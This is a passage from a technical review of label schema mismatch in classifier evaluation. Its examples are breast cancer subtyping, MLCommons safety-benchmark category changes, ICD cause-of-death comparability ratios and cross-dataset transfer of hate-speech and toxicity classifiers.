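Liu and colleagues stress that the six-point gain comes from the change in the evaluation rule, not from better discrimination between subtypes. A hospital would be mistaken to read the gain as progress. It would also be mistaken to choose between classifiers using the unmasked scores, because on the 694 TCGA patients with more complete data, the mask changed which of three common types of classifier scored highest.

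| Classifier | Accuracy with six possible answers | Accuracy with five |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.34% | 80.55% |
| Random forest | 75.36% | 78.82% |
| XGBoost | 72.05% | 77.95% |

Macro-F1 can change even if every prediction stays the same, because it depends on which classes are averaged. The unmasked TCGA predictions have a macro-F1 of 0.585 averaged over all six training classes and 0.702 over the five PAM50 classes. The second figure is exactly 6/5 of the first because claudin-low has an F1 of zero. The mask raises macro-F1 from 0.585 to 0.757, which Liu and colleagues call an unambiguous benefit. However, masked predictions contain only five classes, so 0.757 is presumably a five-class average. If so, about two thirds of the rise comes from dropping claudin-low's zero from the average, and only one third, from 0.702 to 0.757, comes from changed predictions.

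Training on five classes from the start works about as well if the researcher handles the sixth sensibly. On TCGA-BRCA, a model trained without the 91 claudin-low patients reached 80.04%, while one trained with those patients relabelled Basal-like reached 76.90%. In the group of 694, the mask moved only 34 of 64 supposed claudin-low tumours to Basal-like, the obvious neighbour, and moved 19 to Luminal A and 11 to other subtypes. On GSE21653, relabelling did better than leaving the patients out (72.18% against 69.55%), so neither rule is better on every dataset.

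### Correcting the class frequencies separately

The cohorts also differ in how common each subtype is. Luminal A makes up 36% of the METABRIC training patients and 51% of the TCGA patients, so a classifier trained on METABRIC will tend to predict Luminal A too rarely in TCGA. Liu and colleagues correct for this in a separate step with expectation-maximisation (EM), which estimates the subtype frequencies in TCGA from the classifier's predictions, without labels.

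Write p<sub>k</sub>(x) for the probability of class k for patient x, π<sub>k</sub> for the current estimate of the class's frequency, and π<sub>k</sub><sup>0</sup> for its frequency in the training data. Starting from the training frequencies, EM repeats two steps until the estimates stop changing:

1. Multiply each p<sub>k</sub>(x) by π<sub>k</sub> / π<sub>k</sub><sup>0</sup>, then rescale each patient's probabilities so that they add up to 1.
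2. Set π<sub>k</sub> to the average of p<sub>k</sub>(x) over all patients.

| Correction | TCGA-BRCA accuracy | TCGA-BRCA macro-F1 | GSE21653 accuracy | GSE21653 macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.76% | 0.585 | 63.16% | 0.504 |
| Mask | 79.74% | 0.757 | 68.42% | 0.626 |
| Mask and EM | 80.65% | 0.737 | 74.06% | 0.683 |
| EM without the mask | 75.99% | 0.586 | 68.42% | 0.541 |

On TCGA-BRCA, the mask adds 59 correct answers and EM adds nine. On GSE21653, the mask adds 14 and EM adds 15, so the paper's description of the mask as the dominant correction does not hold for that dataset. EM also lowers macro-F1 on TCGA-BRCA because it favours the most common subtype over rare ones.

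### Why the predictions did not reveal the missing class

Running EM without the mask tests whether a researcher could tell from unlabelled predictions that a class is missing. If so, the estimated frequency of claudin-low would fall to zero, but it settled at 0.0751 in TCGA-BRCA and 0.0719 in GSE21653. The classifier gives many tumours some probability of being claudin-low, and a rare class would also produce an average of 7.5%.

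The true value of zero also describes the labels and may not hold for the tumours themselves. TCGA-BRCA may well contain tumours that would be labelled claudin-low in METABRIC but are given another label under PAM50, in which case the estimate of 7.5% could be roughly right about the biology. Unlabelled data can't show which label the annotators used.

Liu and colleagues also tried detectors designed to find missing classes. One compared the total probability assigned to each class with the amount expected from the training data, and it had almost no power. Another fitted statistical models with four, five or six classes and chose the best, with a penalty for complexity. It reported missing classes in 27 of 30 simulated cohorts that had all six.

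A simple rule based on the EM estimates did much better in a later test on 720 simulated cohorts. The team had underrated it because their scoring gave zero to any detector that correctly found no missing classes. The rule's detection F1 was 0.995 when only the set of classes changed, but dropped to 0.543 when the gene data also shifted strongly and the class frequencies changed, as may happen between real hospitals. The paper does not claim that detection is impossible in principle, but it recommends taking the list of allowed classes from a cohort's documentation and warns that reading it from the test labels would leak information about the answers.

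Claudin-low is a small class, with 9.5% of the training patients, so the team also simulated the loss of other classes. The mismatch reduced accuracy by 1.74 points when claudin-low was missing and by 11.33 points when Luminal A, the most common subtype, was missing. All of this loss was recoverable. Merging one class into another reduced accuracy the most. With Luminal B recorded as Luminal A, accuracy was a respectable 79.43%, but a correction would have added 12.0 points. When annotators recorded a class at a tenth of its usual rate, the class was hard to detect if it was common. Detection F1 was 0.967 for claudin-low, 0.067 for Luminal B and zero for Luminal A.

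These simulations are more reliable for ranking the patterns by severity than for estimating the size of the loss. They draw artificial patients from simple statistical distributions, and the mask's real gain on TCGA-BRCA was 5.98 points, more than three times the simulated loss for the same class. The real data come from only two cohorts, both missing the same class.

### Label schema drift

A mismatch can also arise within a single project when its schema changes between versions, which is called label schema drift. One example is the safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) listed 13 categories of hazardous chatbot responses, including Elections and Specialized Advice, and MLCommons expected to update the list often. Version 1.0, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe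 in *AILUMINATE*, has 12 categories because electoral advice is now part of Specialized Advice.

Folding one category into the other also changed what counts as unsafe. Version 0.5 did not yet test Elections, but mentioned election misinformation as a reason for including such hazards. The model card for Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model built on the older 13 categories, defines Elections as factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes. Under version 1.0, annotators ignore accuracy and check only whether a response gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer. For a question such as when the polls close, the two rules disagree on two of the four possible kinds of answer: correct without a disclaimer and incorrect with one.

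| Answer | Older category, in Meta's wording | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a disclaimer | Safe | Safe |
| Correct, without a disclaimer | Safe | Unsafe |
| Wrong, with a disclaimer | Unsafe | Safe |
| Wrong, without a disclaimer | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A crosswalk from Elections to Specialized Advice would follow the official category change but still carry over wrong labels. A guard model that applied the older definition perfectly, when scored against the newer one, would appear to miss correct answers that lack a disclaimer and to wrongly flag incorrect answers that include one. Policies in force at the same time can conflict in the same way, and Meta notes that guard models are difficult to compare because each follows its own policy.

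Drift is harder to notice when a category keeps its name. Version 0.5 lists prostitution and indecent exposure under Sex-Related Crimes, but version 1.0 mentions neither. The newer list only gives examples, so some or all annotators might still count both offenses.

MLCommons uses version numbers to handle drift. Under the rules in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, anyone who publishes a result must state the version and declare results from deprecated versions "obsolete". New results from an old version may appear in scientific publications only alongside results from the newest version. These rules discourage misleading comparisons, but they don't show how much of a change in a system's grade comes from the new definitions, because the prompts may have changed as well.

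### Comparability ratios in official statistics

Government statisticians measure this effect directly. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which determines how countries count causes of death, goes through a major revision every decade or two. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth with deaths in 1999. To measure the break, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996, 80% of that year's total, with the underlying cause coded under both revisions. This is double labelling on a very large scale. For each cause i, they calculated a comparability ratio:

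C<sub>i</sub> = deaths assigned to cause i under the new revision / deaths assigned to cause i under the old revision

The old revision assigned 17,791 of the deaths to septicemia and the new one assigned 21,258, a ratio of 1.1949. An analyst who saw septicemia deaths rise by 19% between 1998 and 1999 would have no evidence that the disease had become more common.

The final ratios on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page *Comparability ratio* range from 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia to 1.5812 for Alzheimer disease. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia is low because a coding rule changed. When a death certificate lists several conditions, the tenth revision more often treats pneumonia as a consequence of another condition and attributes the death to that condition. To compare 1998 with 1999, CDC multiplies the 1998 death rate for a cause by that cause's ratio.

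The ratio of new to old counts also limits how well a classifier built for the old labels can score against the new ones. For every 100 deaths that a perfect ninth-revision classifier attributes to Alzheimer disease, the tenth revision counts about 158, so the classifier's recall on the new labels can be at most 100/158, or 0.63. For influenza and pneumonia, the tenth revision counts only about 70 deaths for every 100, so precision can be at most 0.70.

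These are only upper limits, because the ratio measures a net effect. Anderson and colleagues warn that a ratio can be 1.00 even when deaths have moved into and out of a category, if the numbers are equal. The same could happen with the election answers. If correct answers without a disclaimer were as common as wrong answers with one, both definitions would give the same number of unsafe answers, even though many individual labels had changed. Someone re-evaluating a classifier therefore needs the full table of old labels against new ones, which can be compiled from the same double-labelled records.

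A ratio may not apply to every group either. The CDC cautions against using the national figures for particular ages, races or sexes, because their mix of causes of death may differ. A ratio from one collection of chatbot responses may also not apply to another, because the share of answers with disclaimers could be quite different.

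## Toxicity and hate-speech classifiers tested across datasets

Researchers have published dozens of abusive-language datasets with similar label names but different guidelines, and several teams have tested how the differences affect classifiers. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) is an early comparison of six English datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | What annotators marked |
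|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 16,914 tweets | Racism and sexism, under eleven criteria that include using a slur, criticizing a minority without a well-founded argument and supporting certain hashtags |
| Davidson | 24,802 tweets | Hate speech (hatred of a group, or language meant to degrade its members), offensive language, or neither |
| Evalita | 4,000 tweets | Misogyny, in five subtypes |
| HatEval | 9,000 tweets | Hate speech against women or immigrants |
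| TRAC | 12,000 Facebook posts | Overt or covert aggression |
| Kaggle | 159,571 Wikipedia comments | Toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate |

A tweet that uses a racial slur between friends meets the first Waseem criterion for hate speech, but it could count as merely offensive under Davidson's definition, which deliberately excludes some uses of highly offensive words. A tweet that degrades gay men is hate speech under Davidson's definition but not in HatEval, which covers only two target groups. TRAC defines covert aggression only as aggression that isn't overt. Fortuna and colleagues found no definitions for the Kaggle labels and assumed that Perspective's definitions apply, because the same team developed both.

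The datasets' labels were mapped to one another so that the datasets could be compared. The mapping equates Waseem's "sexism" with Evalita's "misogyny", combines Davidson's "hate speech" and "offensive language" into "toxicity", and renames Kaggle's "identity hate" as "hate speech". It keeps TRAC's "aggression" separate from "toxicity" because TRAC's label is also meant to cover subtler hostility.

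The Kaggle labels sometimes conflict. Under the annotation instructions, the five labels other than "toxic" are subtypes of toxicity, yet 317 comments labelled obscene, 301 labelled insult, 54 labelled identity hate and 22 labelled threat lack the "toxic" label. These groups may overlap. The 317 obscene comments equal about 2% of the roughly 16,200 comments with any negative label, so the effect on most scores would be small, but a researcher who maps "obscene" to "toxic" will label these comments differently from one who uses the "toxic" column.

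### Distances between categories

Fortuna and colleagues also measured how similar the categories' texts are. They represented each message by the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together). They then averaged the message vectors in each category to get its centroid and compared centroids by cosine distance. Davidson's hate speech was close to Kaggle's identity hate and HatEval's hate speech, but further from Waseem's. Waseem's sexism was closer to Kaggle's "toxic" than to Evalita's misogyny, although the crosswalk treats sexism and misogyny as the same category.

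These distances measure differences in the vocabulary of the positive examples, which depends on the platform and search terms as well as the definition. For example, the Kaggle categories mostly lie close together, which the team suspects is partly because they share many comments and are the only categories drawn from Wikipedia.

The same caution applies to their finding that racism in Waseem's dataset was the most homogeneous category, which they took as a sign of a clear definition. *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language* (Seemann, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that a single user wrote 96% of the racist posts in that dataset, so the homogeneity may reflect one person's style.

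### Perspective's scores on each category

The team then ran Perspective's toxicity classifier on each category, using only messages from that category and messages the dataset marks as harmless. F1 was highest for toxicity and offensive language, lower for hate speech, and lowest for aggression, racism, severe toxicity and threats. F1 also varied between datasets with the same standardized label. For toxicity, Perspective did better on Davidson than on Kaggle, and worse still on TRAC's aggression. For hate speech, it did better on Davidson than on HatEval, and worst on Kaggle.

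Some of this variation may come from differences in how common positive labels are. A classifier that flags every message gets an F1 of 2π/(1+π), where π is the share of messages in the test labeled positive.

| Test | Share of positives | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, toxicity | 83% | 0.91 |
| Kaggle, toxicity | about 10% | 0.18 |
| TRAC, aggression | 58% | 0.73 |
| Davidson, hate speech | about 26% | 0.41 |
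| HatEval, hate speech | 42% | 0.59 |

Class balance alone could explain why Perspective scored higher on Davidson's toxicity than on Kaggle's, but not why it scored low on TRAC, where positives are far more common than in Kaggle. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that TRAC's aggression and toxicity should not be merged. That is sensible, although TRAC's covert aggression includes satire and rhetorical questions, which would be hard to detect under any definition.

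Class balance can't explain the hate speech result either, since positives are less common in Davidson than in HatEval. A likely reason is that the test excluded Davidson's offensive tweets, while HatEval's negatives include abuse aimed at people other than women and immigrants. Seemann and colleagues found such tweets in a sample of HatEval. A high toxicity score from Perspective would be correct for these tweets but would count as a false positive.

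Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize...?*, extended the comparison to nine datasets. They merged similar categories, trained four kinds of classifier (BERT, ALBERT, fastText and a support vector machine), and tested models trained on one dataset on the others. How well a model transferred depended on the kind of classifier, its score on its own dataset, and the category. Models trained on "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better than those trained on "hate speech", probably because specific words often identify text in the broader categories. If so, good transfer between two "toxic" datasets may show only that both contain a lot of swearing, and their annotators could still disagree about politely worded contempt.

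### English and German datasets

Seemann and colleagues compared the guidelines of five English and four German datasets. Even guidelines that use the same terms define them differently. For example, HASOC puts threats of violence under offensive language, whereas Davidson and HatEval include them in their definitions of hate speech. A mapping that carries over only HASOC's "hate" label would therefore miss threats.

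The team also checked 500 items per dataset against that dataset's own guideline, where it had one, and counted the labels they considered controversial.

| Dataset | Controversial labels |
|---|---|
| HASOC, English | 25% |
| OLID (English) | 13.6% |
| TRAC-2020 (English) | 10.8% |
| GermEval 2021 (German) | 8.2% |
| HatEval (English) | 4.2% |
| HASOC, German | 2% |
| GermEval 2019 (German) | 1.6% |
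| GermEval 2018 (German) | 0.8% |

These rates mostly reflect annotation errors, missing context and borderline cases, and don't measure differences between definitions. Both groups of HASOC annotators had the same short guideline, but the English labels were controversial more than twelve times as often as the other group's. Two datasets can therefore conflict substantially even when their written definitions are the same.

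Seemann and colleagues chose three GermEval datasets because these have nearly the same categories and similar guidelines, which should make transfer easy. They trained three simple word-count classifiers and compared the average macro-F1 with that of classifiers trained on each test set's own training data.

| Training data | Change on 2018 test | Change on 2019 test | Change on 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|
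| 2018 | (baseline) | +0.19 | −3.23 |
| 2018 and 2019 | +2.51 | +3.70 | −3.76 |
| All three | similar to the row above | similar to the row above | −1.87 |
| 2021 | −8.22 | −5.23 | (baseline) |

The 2018 and 2019 datasets combine well, as expected, since most of the 2019 training data came from the 2018 collection. The 2021 dataset does not combine well with other data. Classifiers did worse on it when its training data was combined with other datasets than when they trained on that data alone.

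The 2021 organizers said their concept of toxicity was the same as in earlier years, but their codebook also lists shouting (capital letters and repeated punctuation), disparaging sarcasm and accusations of lying. Their annotators also read the surrounding discussion, which the published dataset leaves out. One comment labelled toxic reads only "Oh dear we do not want to imagine that at all". Seemann and colleagues blame the broader categories, the use of context and the move from Twitter to Facebook, but their experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

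### Datasets about different topics

Some datasets cover only one kind of hate speech. In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) distinguished general datasets (Davidson and Founta) from specific ones, which they sorted into gender and race groups. They reduced all labels to "hateful" and "normal", and trained five language models on single datasets and on mixtures. The table shows the macro-F1 scores for one of the models, T5.

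| Test set | Own training data | Davidson and Founta | All gender datasets | All gender and race datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 92.7 | 93.9 | 61.7 | 68.3 |
| Founta | 81.1 | 81.4 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| Evalita (gender) | 67.0 | 61.8 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| IberEval (gender) | 84.9 | 59.5 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Waseem, sexism | 85.8 | 52.2 | 85.1 | 87.9 |
| HatEval, women | 46.3 | 54.6 | 47.8 | 54.6 |
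| Waseem, racism | 87.0 | 73.7 | 46.5 | 85.4 |
| HatEval, immigrants | 38.7 | 51.0 | 43.0 | 44.3 |

Merging Davidson and Founta did no harm here, but the team had first removed every tweet labelled offensive, abusive or spam, which left 5,590 tweets from Davidson. The removed tweets were largely the ones that a broad and a narrow definition would label differently. The two datasets' rules may well agree on most of the remaining tweets, which are either hate speech or ordinary tweets.

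Bourgeade and colleagues could not remove a similar conflict from the specific datasets. Evalita's annotators looked only for misogyny, so a racist tweet in that dataset counts as "normal" unless it is also misogynous. The team acknowledges this inconsistency and accepts it as part of the experiment.

Training on a mix of the gender datasets raised the scores on Evalita and IberEval considerably. Part of this gain may come from overlap between the training mix and the test sets, because most of HatEval's tweets about women came from the Evalita and IberEval collections.

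Models trained on two datasets about the same topic can also learn very different things. Bourgeade and colleagues tested their T5 models on 6,196 tweets that express hate implicitly. The model trained on HatEval's tweets about immigrants flagged 52.4% of the test tweets about Black people and 66.5% of those about immigrants. The model trained on Waseem's racist tweets flagged 2.4% of those about Black people, 1.3% of those about immigrants and 40.0% of those about Muslims. All the test tweets are hateful, so these figures measure only recall, but the differences between groups suggest that the Waseem model had learned mainly to detect racism against Muslims.

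Models trained on HatEval's own immigrant tweets scored only about 38 to 42 on its test set, while training T5 on Founta raised its score from 38.7 to 64.5. Bourgeade and colleagues attribute this to a large difference between HatEval's training and test tweets. Training on a dataset's own data therefore does not always give the best score on its test set, even though both were labeled under the same guideline.

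### A union of thirteen datasets

*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) provides the strongest evidence for merging datasets. It merged 13 datasets into one of 83,230 English tweets, 33% of them hateful, and trained four language models and one simpler classifier. It tested these on the 12 datasets that contain both hateful and other tweets, giving each dataset the same weight. The table shows results for BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets. Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) was the best single dataset to train on.

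| Training data | Tweets | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Union of all datasets | 58,213 | 70.1 |
| Sample of the union, half of it hateful | 5,290 | 68.6 |
| MHS alone | 5,291 | 58.3 |

The sample scored ten points higher than MHS with the same number of tweets, so the advantage doesn't come from size alone. The other four classifiers showed the same pattern. Merging also helped with the finer task of identifying the group a tweet attacks. TimeLMs, another model trained on tweets, averaged an F1 of 71.6 after training on the union and 35.9 after training on only one of the datasets, HateXplain. A union can fill gaps in a single dataset's coverage. HateXplain has only 30 tweets about disability, and none of the models trained on it alone recognized any such tweet in the test.

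Antypas and Camacho-Collados chose their mapping rules with some care:

- Sexism, racism and other specific kinds of hate count as hate speech.
- MHS has a continuous hate score, which they split where its creators recommend.
- In OLID, an offensive tweet counts as hate speech only if it targets a group. They assume that such a tweet probably attacks a protected characteristic.
- In datasets that separate hate speech from offensive language, such as Davidson and HASOC, only the hate speech counts.
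- Where a dataset includes the individual annotations, two annotators who agree are enough for a label, even without a majority.

The rules seem to treat insults against individuals differently depending on the dataset. Only 5,451 of Davidson's 24,783 tweets remain, so most of the offensive tweets, which made up about 77% of the original, must have been dropped. OLID keeps 13,689 of its 14,100 tweets, so its insults against individuals seem to count as "not hate". This may help explain why BERTweet trained on the union scored 90.2 on Davidson and 59.4 on OLID, since OLID's test set probably includes the difficult middle category that is mostly missing from Davidson's.

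The comparison also favours the union, because all 12 test sets come from datasets that contributed training tweets. The MHS model was trained on only one of those datasets. The union's setup is similar to the random split described earlier, in which a model can learn a separate rule for each source. The study doesn't include a leave-one-dataset-out test.

Two test sets made up mostly of hateful tweets also enlarge the union's lead. One, on prejudice against East Asians during the Covid-19 pandemic, contains 746 hateful tweets and 21 others. Antypas and Camacho-Collados point out that even the weakest model trained on the union reached a macro-F1 of 49.3 on this test set, far above the 19.8 of the best model trained on a single dataset, but labelling every tweet hateful would also give 49.3. The other test set, from Waseem, has 301 hateful tweets and 85 others. Without these two, BERTweet's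 lead when trained on the union rather than MHS falls from about 12 points to 6, and its lead when trained on the equal-sized sample falls from 10 to 5.

Merging also lowered some scores. BERTweet scored 65.5 on HatEval when trained on MHS and 57.1 when trained on the union. On a dataset of tweets about the 2020 US election, it scored 67.7 and 59.5, respectively. The drop on HatEval may be partly due to the mismatch between HatEval's training and test tweets, since the union includes HatEval's training data. BERT had a larger drop on the election tweets, from 73.5 when trained on that dataset alone to 60.5 when trained on the union.

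The only test on an unfamiliar source uses 171 tweets from 2022, of which a single annotator marked 20 as hateful. On these tweets, the union did slightly better than the best single dataset for three of the five classifiers, equally well for one and worse for one. The equal-sized sample did better than the single dataset every time, by 7.5 to 24.5 points. That supports the use of varied training data, but the sample also had a larger share of hateful tweets than the single datasets, and each hateful tweet in the test changes recall by five points.

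### Results from 2025 and 2026

Scores still vary widely between datasets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, tested four detectors on four benchmarks and reported these F1 scores.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 | Cardiff-RoBERTa | LFTW-RoBERTa | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet | 85.3 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| HateXplain | 79.9 | 71.7 | 72.4 | 63.5 |
| Davidson | 75.8 | 90.8 | 82.3 | 73.6 |
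| MHS | 55.5 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 71.8 |

Meta's Llama Guard 3 is the best detector on HateBenchSet and the worst on MHS, while Detoxify's ranking is the reverse. Zhang and colleagues suggest imbalanced training data as a cause but don't test whether differing definitions of hate speech matter. The texts also differ, since language models wrote those in HateBenchSet and people wrote those in MHS.

Merging datasets still produces both gains and losses. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, combined datasets in 14 languages and counted only labels for hate speech as positive. Compared with training on one language, training on all of them raised macro-F1 on seven test sets, by up to 5 points, and lowered it on the other seven, by up to 16 points for Persian and Malay. The researchers consider most of the datasets' definitions broadly consistent. Linguistic similarity predicted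 transfer better than the other factors they measured. Merging only groups of languages that transferred well to one another caused no losses, but the researchers had used the transfer results to choose those groups.

Researchers also still differ in how they map the same labels. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges 16 datasets and counts offensive tweets in Davidson and HateXplain as hate, which its authors acknowledge is a simplification. In its version of HateXplain, 59% of the items are hateful, compared with 31% in the version by Antypas and Camacho-Collados, which also leaves out posts from outside Twitter. For Davidson, going by the original label counts, the choice raises the hateful share from 25% to about 83%. Two papers' scores on "Davidson" may therefore measure different concepts.

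*Translate, then Detect* (2025) deliberately makes no distinction between toxicity and hate speech across its ten benchmarks. It acknowledges that the concepts differ, but says that most evaluation datasets use the terms almost interchangeably and that this should have little effect on its findings. That may be true, because the paper tests whether translating a text before classifying it helps, and results with and without translation are scored against the same labels. The same assumption would be risky in a study comparing detectors.

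New datasets are unlikely to resolve inconsistencies in labeling soon. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) finds that most researchers still create their labels from scratch, so a label set typically serves only one dataset. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (2025) reports that merging datasets can improve classifiers but calls for more systematic tests of how much each added dataset contributes.

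### Texts and definitions change together

When a classifier is tested on another dataset, the definition of toxicity or hate speech usually changes, but so do the topics, authors, search terms, share of positives and annotators. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that earlier work attributes poor transfer to both inconsistent labelling criteria and the quirks of individual datasets. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) adds that tests across datasets usually lack a clear measure of how much the data has changed.

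*Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) uses one labelling scheme for tweets on five topics. Models trained on other topics recovered on average 96% of the performance on the target topic. T5 trained on Davidson and Founta reached only about 61% of its usual score on Waseem's sexist tweets, and a change of topic alone seems unlikely to explain that drop. However, the five topics also shared a platform and a collection method, so the rest of the drop can't all be attributed to differences in label definitions.

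Other evidence suggests that gaps in the training data matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic hate speech about 34 identity groups, labelled under a single definition. Its average F1 on the four benchmarks rose from 70.7 to 78.4, although each benchmark still used its own definition of hate speech.

Double labelling applies two guidelines to the same texts, and the thirteen datasets contained some material for it. One dataset on sexism included some of Waseem's tweets, annotated again under its own guideline. Antypas and Camacho-Collados left these tweets out of the Waseem part to avoid duplicates, which was reasonable for training a classifier. However, comparing the old and new labels would have shown how often the two teams disagreed.

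## Separating a change of definition from a change of data

A classifier's score can fall from one dataset to the next because of different items, different class frequencies, annotator error or a different label definition. Suppose a classifier finds 270 of the 300 toxic comments among 1,000 and wrongly flags 35 others, for an F1 of 0.89. On a second dataset of 1,000 comments, its F1 is 0.63. Any one of these causes could explain the drop, and the scores alone don't show which did.

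| Cause | Change in the second dataset | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The toxic comments contain unfamiliar slang, and the classifier finds only 155 of the 300 | 0.63 |
| Class frequencies | Only 50 comments are toxic, and the classifier handles each class as well as before | 0.63 |
| Annotator error | Annotators get 22% of the labels wrong at random | 0.63 |
| Definition | A narrower guideline excludes 135 of the 300 toxic comments, and the classifier still finds 90% of the rest | 0.63 |

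Separating a change of definition from a change of data is what statisticians call an identification problem. Several explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. To isolate one cause, a researcher has to vary it and keep the others fixed.

| Cause | What to keep the same | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Guideline and annotators | The dataset the items come from |
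| Class frequencies | Guideline and the mix of items within each class | The share of positives, by reweighting |
| Annotator error | Items and guideline | The annotators |
| Definition | Items and the pool of annotators | The guideline |

A change in class frequencies is the easiest cause to check because checking it requires no new labels. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy and F1 can differ substantially when only the share of positives changes. Recall and the false positive rate (the share of negatives that the classifier flags) don't depend on that share. In the class-frequency example they stay at 0.90 and 0.05, which rules out the other three causes. The narrower definition leaves recall at 0.90 but raises the false positive rate to 0.19. However, a batch of harmless comments full of swearing could produce the same pattern.

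Statistical methods can partly separate a change in the items from a change in their labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares a model's error on a set of items that could have come from either dataset. Write R₁(x) and R₂(x) for the classifier's expected error on items like x under the labels of datasets 1 and 2. The total change in error is the sum of three parts:

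- the change in average R₁ from dataset 1's items to the shared items
- the average of R₂ − R₁ over the shared items
- the change in average R₂ from the shared items to dataset 2's items

Only the middle part comes from the labels. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that economists have long split income gaps between groups in a similar way. The method works only where the two datasets contain comparable items. It also combines everything that changes an item's label into one number, including annotator carelessness and context that only one team could see. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change in class definitions "annotation shift" and says correcting it may require new labels for at least some of the data.

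### Double labelling needs a baseline

Double labelling keeps the items fixed, so changes in the items or class frequencies cannot affect the result. But annotators make mistakes and differ in judgment, so they would disagree on some items even if both groups had the same guideline.

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a way to allow for this. Their cross-kappa measures agreement between two groups that label the same items, corrected for chance. They then divide it by the geometric mean of the agreement within each group:

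normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa within group 1 × kappa within group 2)

A value near 1 means that the groups differ from each other about as much as members of the same group do. The team tested the measure on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by annotators in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest.

| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
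|---|---|---|---|
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For awe, the low agreement between cities mostly reflects low agreement within each city. For contentment, annotators within each city agree fairly well, but agreement between the two cities is no better than chance.

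These three groups had the same instructions, so the differences come from the annotators. Wong and colleagues say the method also applies to a change of guideline. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments are toxic under a broad definition, and only 165 of those are toxic under a narrow one. Error-free annotators would have a kappa of 1 within each group and a cross-kappa of 0.63, so the normalized value would also be 0.63. Wong and colleagues had not yet worked out confidence intervals or tested how the measure behaves when one class is very rare, as hate speech often is.

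### Harmful language under five definitions

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, had crowd workers in the United States relabel texts from the Davidson, TRAC and Kaggle datasets under definitions of five terms: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful and "HOTA", which means any of the other four. The researchers counted Davidson's hate speech and offensive language as separate datasets, making four. Each of five batches contained 50 texts from each dataset, half of them harmful according to the original labels. The instructions gave the same examples each time and changed only the term and its definition.

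The paper is unclear about whether every definition covered every text. It says the team applied each definition to five sets of data, but elsewhere gives a count of 200 texts per definition, or 50 from each dataset. Many of the reported accuracies, such as 0.75 and 0.69, can't come from a single test on 50 texts, so each definition probably covered all 1,000. The paper doesn't report how often two definitions gave the same text different labels, which would have been the most direct measure of the mismatch.

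Agreement was generally low. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0.5 for toxicity and HOTA, the two definitions with the most consistent results from round to round. Labelling a dataset for its original concept didn't improve agreement much. Annotators labelled Davidson's hate speech data more consistently for toxicity than for hate speech.

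Low agreement limits how much of the disagreement between datasets can be due to definitions. Let w be the share of texts on which two annotators with the same definition disagree, and d the share on which the two definitions differ. If annotators' deviations are unrelated to the definitions, two annotators with different definitions will disagree on a share of

w + d(1 − 2w)

With an alpha of 0.4 and equally common labels, w is 0.30. Two annotators would then disagree on 30% of texts if the definitions were identical, and on 34% if the definitions differed on a tenth of the texts. Most of the 34% would therefore not be due to the difference in definitions. Majority votes are more stable than single judgments, but comparing them also requires an estimate of how often they would disagree under identical definitions. A high w may still be partly due to a vague definition, which leaves more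 to the annotator's judgment.

The team also trained a BERT classifier on each dataset's original labels and tested it against both the original and the new labels. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on texts from its own dataset.

| Dataset | Original labels | Toxic | Hateful | Offensive | Abusive | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hate speech | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
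| Davidson, offensive | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| TRAC | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Kaggle | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

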